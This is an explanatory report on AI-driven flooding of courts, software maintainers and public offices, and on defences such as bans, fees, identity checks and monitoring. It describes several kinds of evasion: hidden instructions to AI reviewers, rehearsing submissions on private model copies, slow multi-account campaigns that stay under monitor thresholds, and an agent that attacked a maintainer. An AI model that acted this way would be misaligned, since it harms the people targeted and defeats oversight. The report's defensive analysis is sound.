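In September, n-tv's *KI-Anträge sorgen für Klagewelle am Sozialgericht* (2026) reported that emergency cases at a north German social court had more than doubled in a year. By then, the president of the Federal Social Court had warned in an interview with Rath in *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* (2026) that AI-written emergency applications could block the courts. In November, according to taz, state justice ministers called for countermeasures, possibly including a fee.

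AI may not be the main cause, though. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) reports that emergency cases against job centres, which pay basic income support, rose by 125% in the first seven months of 2026. The study behind that figure gives growing hardship as a possible explanation, and a group that supports claimants says job centres have become harsher. Many claimants also turn out to be right. In 2025, about a third of completed lawsuits against job centres led to at least a partial correction, and the job centres' own errors or omissions were decisive in 51% of successful objections.

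It's hard to distinguish the effects of hardship from those of AI because the courts don't count AI-written submissions. In an answer published by the Bundestag, the German government said it had no concrete findings of a recent increase in such submissions in other branches of the courts. The two causes could easily combine, since a chatbot is most useful to someone who has just lost a benefit and can't find a lawyer.

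The judges' association Neue Richter*innenvereinigung (2026) points out that courts have a duty to carefully examine the arguments in long AI-written letters, so other people may have to wait longer.

Family courts may face a larger number of persistent senders. In *Den Rechtsstaat nicht nur KI-fähig, sondern auch KI-fest machen!*, a press release for the same association, Reeßing (2026) asks lawmakers to allow advance charges for applications that only repeat ones the court has already dealt with properly.

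### Suing without a lawyer in the United States

The best outcome data come from US federal courts. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) covers about 2.8 million civil cases filed between 2008 and 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, plaintiffs represented themselves in 11.3% of cases. Afterwards the share was 16.9% and still rising by about three percentage points a year. Self-represented filings rose from an average of 4,152 a quarter to 6,423, while filings by lawyers fell slightly.

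Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, used prisoners as a comparison group, which is a good choice if prisoners have less access to chatbots. By fiscal 2025, self-representation in other cases had risen by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' petitions, or by 5.7 points after adjusting for earlier trends.

Cohen-Sasson tested the text of 12,842 complaints from two categories, civil rights and "other statutory" cases, for signs of AI writing. The test combined three features that are common in AI-written text: sentences of similar length, frequent use of certain words, and a varied vocabulary. Some people write like this without AI, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the share of pre-ChatGPT complaints that the test also flagged. That left 13.9% of the later complaints written without a court's standard form. The figure is probably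 a rough minimum for AI use, because the test can't detect someone who used a chatbot for research or rewrote its draft.

| Freely written complaints after ChatGPT's release | Signs of AI drafting | No such signs |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff's first appearance in the sample | 79% | 70% |
| Dismissed | 61% | 54% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 48% | 39% |
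| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

(The last three rows cover only finished cases. The difference in wins could easily be chance, because only 47 of the cases with signs of AI drafting had a clear judgment.)

The complaints with signs of AI cited more law but did worse. AI may add citations without supplying the facts a judge needs, or people may file weaker cases because drafting takes less effort. A chatbot that agrees too readily with its user could also make a weak case look strong. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

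The row on first appearances is the most relevant to fatigue. Complaints with signs of AI came disproportionately from new filers. If tireless agents were helping obsessive litigants sue repeatedly, more of these complaints should have come from repeat filers. The main change therefore seems to be that more people are filing a first lawsuit, rather than that the same people keep going for longer. Serial litigants may still be using AI in ways the test doesn't detect, or filing in state courts, which the study doesn't cover.

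The increase of about 2,270 filings a quarter averages roughly 24 for each of the 94 federal districts, which is a real burden but not an overwhelming one. Early dismissals should take less of a judge's time than trials, though someone still has to read each complaint first.

### Maintainers and bug reports

Software maintainers have fewer resources than courts and are often unpaid. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly quotes Tim Hoffman, a maintainer of matplotlib, the library whose rejection of an AI agent's code led to the attack on Shambaugh. Hoffman explains that agents have made code easy to generate, while "review is still a manual human activity" that falls on a few core developers. These developers would have to read all the proposed code even if it were good.

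The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a similar problem with security reports. Their bug bounty paid outsiders for finding security flaws, which gave people a reason to send in whatever a chatbot suggested. In July 2025, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that about 20% of that year's reports were AI-generated junk and that only about 5% of all reports described a real vulnerability. Three or four people typically spent half an hour to three hours each on a report. At those rates, the team spent roughly 30 to 240 hours of work for every real vulnerability.

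Stenberg stopped the payments at the end of January 2026, which removed the reward for careful researchers as well as for people who sent junk.

AI has helped curl too. In September 2025 a researcher, Joshua Rogers, sent the project a long list of possible flaws found with AI tools, which led to about 50 fixes. By the spring of 2026, Stenberg said the project was getting less junk and many more good reports, which took up hours every day. Better AI therefore doesn't necessarily reduce maintainers' work, because they have to fix the problem in a good report, whereas they can close a junk one once they recognise it.

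### Institutions that relied on writing being hard

In *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier on Security), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that many institutions relied on the difficulty of writing and thinking to limit how much they received. The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped taking submissions in 2023 because so many were AI-generated, and later reopened with its own way of screening them out. Schneier and Sanders see the same problem in the floods of letters to newspapers, comments to lawmakers, research papers and job applications.

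The objection is to fraud, such as a lobbyist sending hundreds of letters under the names of different citizens, and not to AI making writing easier. Rich people have always been able to hire someone to write for them, and AI gives that help to everybody else.

O'Reilly describes a June 2025 case in which a Southern California air-quality board considered a rule to phase out gas-powered appliances. The board received more than 20,000 emails against the rule, generated through an AI-powered campaign platform, and rejected the rule by 7 votes to 5. When the agency's staff contacted some of the supposed senders, residents said they didn't know that anyone was using their names. The emails could have changed the vote without exhausting anyone, by making opposition look more common than it was, but nobody can be sure that they did.

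A single burst of 20,000 emails relies on volume rather than persistence, although AI makes the emails harder to recognise as copies. A persistent campaign would send new arguments each time the board reopened the question, and there is little of that in the known cases.

### Tired checkers

Psychologists have studied tired checkers since the 1940s. Norman Mackworth began his experiments because radar operators were missing signals. He had people watch a pointer step around a dial for two hours and report the occasional double step. Within half an hour they had begun to miss noticeably more double steps. This drop in performance during long, monotonous watching is called the vigilance decrement.

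People also miss a larger share of what they are checking for when it is rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

This suggests that a flood of honest files could help a dishonest one get through. Suppose an office receives 100 files, 10 of them fraudulent. If AI helps another 900 honest people apply, the share of fraudulent files falls from 10% to 1%. Checkers may then miss more of the ten, even if they have enough time for every file, because they no longer expect to find fraud. Reading an application isn't the same as glancing at an image, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

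People who supervise AI agents face a similar task. A programming agent may ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, and most requests are harmless. Anthropic has reported that users of its Claude Code agent approve about 93% of these requests. Another Anthropic study found that new users let the agent run without asking in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them probably switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. That may be a sensible response to boredom, but it works only if they notice problems in time.

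A high approval rate can't show whether anyone is reading. For the flooding dataset itself, one researcher reviewed the AI's recommendations on 2,210 candidate cases and followed 98% of them. Most recommendations were to drop a case, usually because nobody had publicly blamed AI, so the model may have been right. But Schmitz and colleagues didn't have a second person repeat the checks, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

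### Evidence that AI makes up

Many checks depend on supporting documents, which used to take some effort to forge. Schmitz and colleagues include a Brazilian case in which people submitted AI-generated medical certificates to claim disability benefit. The authorities responded with AI tools to detect the forgeries.

Company expense audits have the same problem. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AppZen, which sells software for checking expenses, had found that AI-generated receipts made up about 14% of the fraudulent documents submitted that September, compared with none a year earlier. AppZen benefits when companies worry about fake receipts, and the figure covers only the fraud it caught. An employee can now request a forged receipt from an AI in one sentence, and can request another the same way if the accounts department rejects the first.

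Auditors can introduce false evidence themselves. In 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for an Australian government report after an academic noticed invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. The report was an assurance review of the system for penalising welfare recipients who miss their obligations, and Deloitte had used an AI model to help prepare it. The firm had no apparent wish to deceive anyone, and it seems more likely that people trusted the text because it looked finished, which is also what a dishonest applicant would want an auditor to do.

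AI-made evidence makes resubmission more dangerous. An applicant with only one forged certificate has to resubmit it, and a checker who remembers it will reject it again. An AI agent can forge a new certificate each time, with a different doctor and layout, so the attempts are closer to the independent ones in the audit example. Contacting the doctor named on the certificate would expose most of these forgeries, but takes longer than inspecting the document.

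### Reviewers that don't tire

AI can do the checking too. In 21 of the 84 flooding cases, governments responded by introducing AI tools, mostly for a single step of the work. O'Reilly describes Consult, a UK government tool that sorts responses to public consultations by theme. Officials tested it on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. An AI reviewer can check its ten-thousandth file as carefully as its first, so an office with enough money for tokens could largely solve the problem of exhaustion.

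AI reviewers also make mistakes. In the 2025 tests on tax schemes, even the best model accepted a third of the deliberately broken schemes. Newer models would probably do better, but a reviewer that consistently gets one in three cases wrong would be far worse than a tired auditor who gets 15% wrong.

People can also deceive AI reviewers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 230 publications and institutional records on AI in scientific publishing. Some authors have concealed instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. In controlled studies, researchers raised an AI reviewer's score without improving the science, and used its repeated feedback to adjust a paper until the score went up. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that tests on a fixed set of papers can overstate how reliable a reviewer will be once authors adapt to it. They found less evidence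 about what authors do after journals and conferences introduce defences.

Copies of the same model also tend to miss the same bad files. If two human auditors each independently miss 5% of bad files, only 0.25% get past both. Two copies of a model that miss the same 5% would still let 5% through, and a bad file that gets past one office may get past every other office that uses the model.

If an AI reviewer always gives the same answer to the same file, sending it in unchanged 20 times doesn't help the sender. The sender has to change the file instead, which an agent can keep doing without tiring. If the office uses a model that anyone can buy or download, the agent can test each version on its own copy of the model and submit only the one that passes. The office would then see one well-prepared application and have no record of the failed attempts.

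## Rate limits, fees and monitoring as substitutes for fatigue

Most attempts go to someone who can count the failures and ban the sender, such as the operator of a login page, an AI company or a public office. Rehearsals on a private copy of a model are an exception, because no one else receives them. If a ban comes early enough, it matters little that the agent would have kept going for years.

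Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p and that each failure leads to a ban with probability d. Let P be the chance of succeeding before a ban. The sender either succeeds on the first try, or fails without a ban and is back at the start:

P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)P

Solving this for P gives:

P = p ÷ (p + (1 − p)d)

If each try has a success probability of p = 0.001 and a ban probability of d = 0.01, an attacker who never gives up has about a 9% chance of succeeding before being banned. A person who gives up after 20 tries has about a 1.8% chance, so tirelessness still makes success five times as likely. It can't raise the chance above 9%, because a success or a ban ends the campaign after about 91 tries on average.

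The table shows what happens if a banned attacker opens new accounts, assuming p stays at 0.001 and nobody connects the new accounts with the old ones.

| Chance of a ban after each failure | Success with one account | With ten accounts | With 100 accounts | Average accounts per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% | 2 |
| 1% | 9% | 61% | Over 99.9% | 11 |
| 10% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | 101 |

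The attacker needs 1,000 tries per success on average, with or without bans. Bans also make the attacker pay for extra accounts, and the average number of accounts needed is 1 ÷ P. In the middle row, doubling the chance of a ban raises that number from 11 to 21, which costs the attacker about as much as doubling the price of each account. So the price of a new account matters as much as the limit. Eleven accounts cost almost nothing if each requires only an email address, but most people can get only one if it requires a passport.

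### Lockouts, caps and fees

A lockout freezes an account after a few wrong guesses. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so three guesses at a random PIN have a 0.03% chance of success. Temporary lockouts are weaker. If a website allows five guesses an hour, trying every PIN takes about 83 days. Few people would keep guessing for that long, but an AI agent could, so a temporary lockout relies partly on the guesser getting tired.

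Lockouts count failures against the account under attack, so the guesser gains nothing from a new identity. But a guesser who tries three PINs on each of 100,000 accounts would still open about 30 of them. A harasser can also keep the owner locked out by entering wrong PINs every hour.

A per-person cap limits how often someone may submit, like the rule in many countries that a person files one tax return a year. Such caps don't limit length, so they would not have stopped the 4,000-page letters to German courts. They also require knowing which submissions come from the same person, and one actor can evade them by posing as many people, which is called a Sybil attack. *Identity Amortization* (2026) cites a basic result by the computer scientist John Douceur that a system without a central authority can't in general prevent these attacks.

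A fee applies to every try, so an attacker can't avoid it by opening new accounts. If each try cost $1, the attacker in the example would pay about $1,000 per success, while an honest applicant would pay $1. But a dollar is a bigger obstacle for some honest applicants than for others, and attackers may pay with someone else's money. Anthropic describes networks of fake accounts that ran on stolen credit cards and API keys. In one case, an extortion group used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

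### Paying in computing time

*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed a fee in computing time for sending email, an approach now called proof of work. Before sending a message, the sender's computer would have to solve a puzzle based on the message, the recipient and the time. Solving it might take ten seconds, and checking the answer a hundredth of a second. Solving a thousand puzzles would have to take about a thousand times as long as solving one.

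A puzzle that takes ten seconds per message would limit a machine working all day to 8,640 messages, but a friend writing one letter would hardly notice it. Dwork and Naor also let recipients keep a list of regular correspondents who could skip the puzzle, and let approved bulk senders pay instead.

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. (Clayton later worked on the study of bored booter operators.) They estimated that an average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, apart from mailing lists. They then worked out two limits for spammers:

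- A spammer who buys computers spends about $1 a day on each and wants to earn another $1. If advertisers pay 0.1 cents per email, the spammer breaks even at 2,000 emails per machine. Stopping this takes a puzzle of about 43 seconds.
- A spammer may instead hijack other people's computers. With a million of them, keeping spam down to 1% of legitimate email means limiting each to 250 emails a day, or one puzzle of 346 seconds per email.

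Both limits are only slightly above 60, and some people send far more than the average. Laurie and Clayton checked the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Many people switch on their computer briefly to send a batch of email, while a spammer's machines run all day. If sending is measured by the hour, the looser limit would have hindered 5% of legitimate senders and the stricter one 13%.

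Laurie and Clayton concluded that requiring senders to solve a computational puzzle for every email would not work. According to CircleID, a site about internet infrastructure, Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines had made the idea unusable. Adam Back, who had invented a similar scheme, suggested requiring a puzzle only for the first message between strangers. Laurie replied in the mailing-list post *Proof-of-work analysis* (2004) that this might change the numbers but would introduce many complications.

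Proof of work looks even less suitable for AI agents. At Laurie and Clayton's prices, 346 seconds of computing cost about 0.4 cents. That would make spam unprofitable for someone who earns 0.1 cents per email, but it would add little to the costs of a scammer whose agent already uses 50 cents of tokens per conversation.

### Checks at the door

CAPTCHAs, such as distorted letters or a grid of photographs, usually protect the sign-up page. Image-recognition software now solves many of them, and services sell solutions to the rest. Some still hinder agents, as happened in one of Mythos 5's runs in the UK hacking test.

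Proof of personhood aims to give each person exactly one credential. World ID does this with a biometric scan, and "pseudonym parties" hand out credentials to people who turn up in person. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends at most one main credential per person and linking every agent to the person responsible for it, so that others can see when several agents have the same owner. These measures would make a new identity much harder to get.

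*Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that protections like World ID's work only to the extent that people can't resell or share their credentials and agents can't generate them. A person who needs money may well sell a credential they rarely use. Verifying agents is harder still because, as *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out, an operator can copy an agent at almost no cost. There is therefore no natural reason to count a copy as a separate individual.

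A credential is also useless if nobody checks it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined a system in which AI agents review one another and a reviewer can attach proof of payment for the service. On one network, 713 of the 770 reviews with such a proof, or 92.6%, appeared to come from fake identities. The rate was the same for reviews with no evidence. Reviewers declared the proofs themselves, and the system never checked whether the payments had taken place.

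### Making every identity keep turning up

CAPTCHAs and personhood checks share another weakness. Once an account has passed them, keeping it takes almost no resources. *Sustained Participation as a Security Resource* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, September 2026) proposed that each identity should have to prove itself again in every time window, such as every day. The proposal allows either a person or an AI to operate an identity, and aims to prevent one operator from posing as a thousand.

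At the start of each window, the system publishes a new random number. It combines this number with the identity's public key (a code that anyone can use to check that identity's signatures) to generate a small task, so nobody can solve the task in advance or reuse another identity's answer. The answer must arrive, signed, before a deadline. Maleki and colleagues call whatever produces the answers a channel, for example one person or one connection to an AI model. If a channel can answer at most τ tasks before the deadline, keeping s identities alive for T windows takes at least:

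s × T ÷ τ channel-windows

A channel-window is one channel in use for one window. The total is proportional to both the number of identities and the time, and a sign-up check can't achieve this scaling.

To estimate τ, they gave three AI models two kinds of task, with 100 trials of each for every model.

| | Matching a distorted picture | Continuing a number sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 8 seconds | 12 seconds |
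| Models' success rate | 97–100% | 75–78% |
| Average response time | 2.3–3.6 seconds | 1.0–1.8 seconds |
| Tasks per channel before the deadline | 2–3 | 6–12 |
| People's accuracy on similar tasks, from earlier studies | 85–95% | 80–95% |

At three picture tasks per channel, 1,000 identities need 334 simultaneous connections to a model. Renting that many for a few seconds a day isn't difficult. If each answer costs one cent, maintaining 1,000 identities for 30 days costs $300, or 30 cents each. Maleki and colleagues acknowledge that they count channels in their proof, and that converting channels into money requires a separate assumption about prices. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all well behind the models of late 2026.

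The daily task may also tire people more than the agents it is meant to limit. An agent can answer one every day for years, while a person will forget, go on holiday or get sick of it. People may fail the picture task more often than models do, although the figures for people come from other studies with different tasks. Maleki and colleagues warn that such tasks can exclude people with disabilities, and that people can let an agent or a paid worker answer for them.

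A less demanding version requires only one login a day from a particular device. An operator of 1,000 identities would need 1,000 phones or other secure devices. This seems more promising because it makes each identity more expensive without making people solve puzzles. However, the owner of a phone farm pays for the phones once and can use them every day.

### What governments can do about flooding

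Public offices have less freedom than websites because they often have to accept applications from anyone entitled to apply. Governments had responded in 56% of the 84 possible cases of flooding in the dataset. Schmitz and colleagues sort the available responses into those that reduce demand and those that increase capacity.

| Response | How soon it can work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fees, caps, appointments in person, closing online channels | Quickly, even during a surge | Puts off people who are poor or less able with computers |
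| Lower benefits or narrower eligibility | Often needs a political decision | Takes money from people in need and may not reduce the workload |
| Structured forms, shared data and digital identity | Often takes years | Expensive at first and needs several agencies to cooperate |
| AI agents that process applications | Little precedent on a large scale | Legal limits on automated decisions and dependence on a supplier |

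Governments added friction in 14 of the cases. Japanese authorities, for example, blocked some submissions to a public consultation based on the sender's internet address. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. Schmitz and colleagues expect friction to be enough in most cases because it was enough in earlier surges, but they did not measure how well these steps worked. Charging for a welfare application is illegal in many places. Friction may also fail against people who flood an office on purpose.

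The drawback in the first row is serious because an agent removes some friction for its user but not for everyone else. If an office responds to AI-written applications by requiring in-person appointments, a claimant with a disability or an hourly job may lose more than someone who was sending applications in bulk. Such a requirement is a poor replacement for fatigue, which limited someone sending a hundred letters more than someone sending one.

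A narrower measure can avoid some of this. In the Netherlands, companies had been filing objections to property valuations on behalf of owners, and a reform stopped them from collecting fees on certain kinds of objection. The reform made bulk filing less profitable but still let owners object.

For the longer term, Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity in the services most exposed to flooding. It would let an office automatically enforce a cap per claimant. It could also fill in details the government already holds, which makes applying easier for honest people. More than 100 jurisdictions have some form of digital identity, but its quality varies widely.

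### Watching the whole campaign

A rate limit applies to one account at a time, and many harmful campaigns look ordinary when each account is viewed separately. In campaign-level monitoring, an AI company reviews a whole series of actions together. It can do this because it sees the requests its users send, including the failed ones.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes the company's procedure for investigating misuse. Reports come from detection tools, staff, outside partners and public sources. Investigators then review the activity, try to identify who is behind it, ban the accounts, adjust the safeguards and, where relevant, warn governments and other companies. Anthropic took ten days to map the espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025, banning accounts as it found them.

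Illicit distillation shows why linking accounts matters. In distillation, developers train one model on another's answers, and Anthropic calls it "illicit" when it is done covertly and on a huge scale. Anthropic attributes the largest such campaign it has measured to Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds. A cap low enough to stop it would also stop many customers who run programming agents. Another campaign, which Anthropic attributes to the Chinese company Moonshot, sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day.

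Anthropic looks for shared metadata (information about an account's connection and activity) and other signs that accounts belong to the same network. It then tries to trace them to one organisation so it can act against the whole network. But when Anthropic banned a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. In terms of the formula, detection had become quite good, but new identities were still easy to get. Anthropic can now require suspicious users to verify their identity, which makes new identities harder to get.

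OpenAI also starts its investigations from a few accounts and works outwards. Its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into AI-written social media posts led to a fake think tank that published copied academic work. The campaign seems to have reached few people. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes two clusters of accounts that probably came from China, one of which wrote comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts used by scammers in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations.

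These reports are good evidence that monitoring finds organised campaigns. They can't show what share it finds, because a company can describe only the campaigns it noticed. They also concern governments, companies and gangs, which leave far more traces than someone using one account to pester an ex.

### False alarms and privacy

Harmful campaigns are rare among an AI company's users, so even an accurate monitor produces many false alarms. Suppose 100 accounts in a million are running one, and the monitor flags 90% of those and 0.1% of the rest. That gives 90 harmful accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones, so only about 8% of the flags are correct. If a second, independent check confirms 90% of the flagged harmful accounts and 1% of the flagged innocent ones, 81 harmful accounts and about 10 innocent ones remain. The second check makes the results usable, but it costs money, and two checks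 on the same data are rarely independent.

False alarms probably most often affect people with good reasons to persist. A security researcher testing a company's software with permission makes hundreds of failed attempts, just as an attacker does. Asking flagged users for identification harms them less than banning them immediately, though in the example about 1,000 innocent people would have to provide it.

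Monitoring also requires a company to look closely at what people do. While investigating distillation, Anthropic found material from people who had never chosen to use Claude. According to Anthropic, some Chinese companies had secretly passed their own customers' requests to the model. The requests contained names, email addresses, live passwords and, in one case, surveillance camera footage that followed one person. The investigators had a legitimate purpose, but the case shows how much an AI company can learn from its logs.

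Reading millions of conversations used to be too tedious for any company, and that protected users' privacy. AI monitors remove this protection, just as AI agents remove the limit that fatigue placed on misuse.

Systems such as Privacy Pass can enforce a cap more privately. Privacy Pass gives each user a supply of anonymous tokens, and one version limits how many they can spend. A website can then enforce the limit without learning who spent which token. But this anonymity also makes a user's sessions harder to link, so Privacy Pass is better suited to rate limits than to campaign-level monitoring.

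### Campaigns that monitoring misses

No provider can monitor an open-weight model, and distillation can add to the problem because the original model's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. The automated attack on filters described in February 2026 drew enough flags to get an ordinary account banned, but if the attack had used a downloaded model, no provider would have received them.

Attackers can also split their work between AI companies. In a scam that Anthropic uncovered, a network of fake dating apps used Claude for the conversations and other companies' models for the rest. Each company saw only part of the operation, so Anthropic shared its findings with the others. Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, tried to distil the hacking skills of Claude Fable, gave up because of that model's safeguards, and moved to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model.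 Strong safeguards at one company may send a persistent attacker to a weaker one.

People may do much of the work themselves. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* covers a Russian operation that ran a fake research centre in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what the centre published was original research by local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Closing the ChatGPT accounts didn't remove that research.

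Slow campaigns are the hardest to notice. If a monitor flags any account with more than 20 refused requests in a month, an agent with 50 accounts can make 1,000 of them a month without being flagged, and an agent with one account can make as many in 50 months. Few people would keep that up for four years. The company could keep records for longer and look for slower patterns, but that would reduce its users' privacy.

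### Limits that the target has to set

Opening more accounts doesn't get an attacker past a limit on total attempts per target. The target's own systems are often the only place where all the attempts arrive, whichever models and accounts the attacker uses. A bank, for example, can count every wrong guess at a customer's PIN without knowing who is guessing. If each try has a 0.1% chance of success and the target allows 50 in total, the attacker's chance of success is about 4.9%, whether they use one account or a thousand.

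The same idea could help people who face harassment. A social network could limit the total number of messages a person receives from new accounts each day. A harasser with many accounts could still use up the whole limit, which would block messages from well-meaning strangers. A list like Dwork and Naor's, which lets known correspondents skip the limit, would at least let messages from friends and colleagues through.

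Rate limits suit a mailbox better than a court or a benefits office, which can't turn someone away just because the previous fifty applicants were fake. These offices have to rely more on checking identity, keeping earlier rejections on file and verifying documents with whoever issued them. A volunteer who maintains a software project can't do much of this alone, so the limits probably have to come from the site that hosts the project. GitHub, for example, can see that a new account has approached forty projects, while each maintainer sees only one request.

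A target can't limit attempts that never reach it. Someone searching for flaws in a tax code or the public code of a smart contract can examine every line without contacting anybody. The first sign of this search may be a tax return or a withdrawal that already exploits a flaw.

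## Laws and norms on how long to keep trying

Some acts are lawful once but not when someone keeps repeating them. A US debt collector may phone someone about an unpaid bill, for example, but the law presumes that an eighth call within a week is meant to harass. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules before AI agents existed, for people who kept going despite tiredness. Unlike the tenfold-cost test for surveillance, the rules don't depend on how much effort each act takes.

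| Rule | What counts | Who enforces it | Acts done by an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment (England and Wales) | Conduct on at least two occasions towards one person | Police and prosecutors, or the victim in a civil case | Probably count against an operator who ought to know about them |
| Vexatious litigants (California) | Five lost or stalled cases in seven years without a lawyer, or repeated attempts to reopen a decided case | Judges, on their own initiative or at a party's request | Count against the person in whose name the agent files |
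| Vexatious information requests (England, Wales and Northern Ireland) | Burden, repetition and purpose, with no fixed number | The public office, subject to a regulator and a tribunal | AI-written requests are usually valid, but a bot's own requests may not be |
| Debt-collection calls (US) | More than seven calls in seven days about one debt | Federal agencies, or the person who gets the calls | No exception for calls that software places |

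### What each rule counts

The *Protection from Harassment Act 1997* forbids a course of conduct that amounts to harassment if the person responsible "knows or ought to know" that it does. A course of conduct requires at least two occasions when there is one victim, but only one occasion per victim when someone harasses several people to make anyone do something they don't have to do. A person could therefore reach the required number in a minute by having an agent send one threatening message to each of a project's five maintainers to get code accepted.

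The number is low because the conduct must also be harassment, which includes causing alarm or distress, so two polite emails wouldn't qualify. Victims can sue over an actual or expected breach and claim damages for anxiety and financial loss, under a provision quoted in a Court of Appeal judgment from The National Archives. Companies can be defendants in criminal cases too, as Card and Molloy (2016) explain in *Protection from harassment or stalking*.

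The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets a more exact cap on US debt-collection calls in *§ 1006.14 Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct*. Besides limiting collectors to seven calls, it requires them to wait a week after speaking to someone about a debt before phoning again. Calls that the person agreed to within the past week don't count (Code of Federal Regulations, 2025).

The cap limits how often a collector can call, but the calls can continue for any number of weeks. A collector could make one unanswered call a day for a year, 365 calls, without exceeding it, and someone with three debts could get three times as many. But a collector can stay within the cap and still break the rule, such as by making six calls in one day or ignoring a request to stop. Texts and emails don't count towards the seven, but the CFPB also bans harassment in general and considers the combined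 effect of every kind of contact, much like campaign-level monitoring. Seven calls and a series of emails in the same week would probably break that ban.

Courts allow more repetition because people have a right to sue. San Joaquin County Superior Court's *Vexatious Litigants* sets out California's test, which covers people who, within seven years and without a lawyer, have lost at least five cases or left them pending for two years without good reason, not counting small claims. Daily Journal's *Handling vexatious litigants* stresses that the count is strict, so five cases are not enough if the person had a lawyer in one of them. A judge can then forbid the person to file any new case without a lawyer unless a presiding judge gives permission, under Counsel Stack's *California § 391.7*.

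If someone's agent files a hundred lawsuits in a week, none of them adds to this count until a court decides it or two years pass. Judges can act sooner against a person who keeps trying to reopen a decided case. A large number of filings is not enough by itself, and in *AI-Generated Claims Become Litigation Pressure* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advises businesses to seek these orders only when they can document a pattern of abusive filings.

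A Canadian case shows how such an order can cover an agent. After losing his job, Munchang Choi brought claims before about ten courts and agencies in Canada, the US and the UK, nearly all about the same dispute. One filing appeared to contain court cases that an AI had invented. According to Canadian Lawyer's *Lloyd's Register Canada Ltd. v. Choi*, the Federal Court declared him a vexatious litigant and told its registry to reject anything filed "by or on behalf of" him without permission, which would cover documents from an agent. But the order applies only to the Federal Court and could not extend to a related case in the Federal Court of Appeal.

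Orders against one person also don't stop imitators, who would each start with a count of zero. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* describes a plaintiff in California whom a court ordered to pay more than $66,000 in lawyers' fees. He had said he was training five other people to use AI to sue the same firm's clients.

Public offices have no fixed limit to apply. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published guidance on AI-written requests for official information in May 2026 and announced it in *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests*. Under the guidance, *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, using AI doesn't make a request invalid. An office may consider refusing requests that repeat earlier ones, pursue a matter it has already called closed, or aim only to disrupt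 its work. It may also treat many people's requests together if they form a campaign. For a bot that sends requests without human involvement, the ICO points to the basic conditions for a valid request, which include the requester's real name.

Someone who disagrees with a refusal can ask the public body to review it, then complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and appeal to a tribunal. In a case published by Open Court Data, the Financial Ombudsman Service had refused 32 requests as vexatious and carried out three internal reviews before the complaint reached the ICO. An agent that appeals every refusal can create a lot of work even when the public body is right to refuse.

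### Who meant to keep going?

All four rules apply to people and organisations, and many criminal laws also require intent. If a person sends a thousand messages after the target has asked them to stop, a court can infer intent because each message took some effort. If an agent sends them, the operator may only have given it a goal and not checked on it again. Agents therefore make repetition easier to produce and weaker as evidence of the operator's intent.

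*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) suggests looking at the decision to run the agent. Courts already infer intent from conduct, and attribute it to companies, which have no minds. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for US criminal laws, people are reckless if they consciously ignore a substantial and unjustifiable risk, even if they don't want the harm. The paper argues that as it becomes better known that agents persist, whoever deploys one will find it harder to claim surprise.

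Gervais and Nay support this with an experiment in which an agent had to build a small web server with a login. They introduced missing software, file permission errors, blocked ports and corrupted settings. In 50 trials the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up, and it almost never simply repeated a failed command. It finished most often when it faced all four kinds of fault at once. They think this was because small workarounds no longer helped, so the agent tried a completely new approach.

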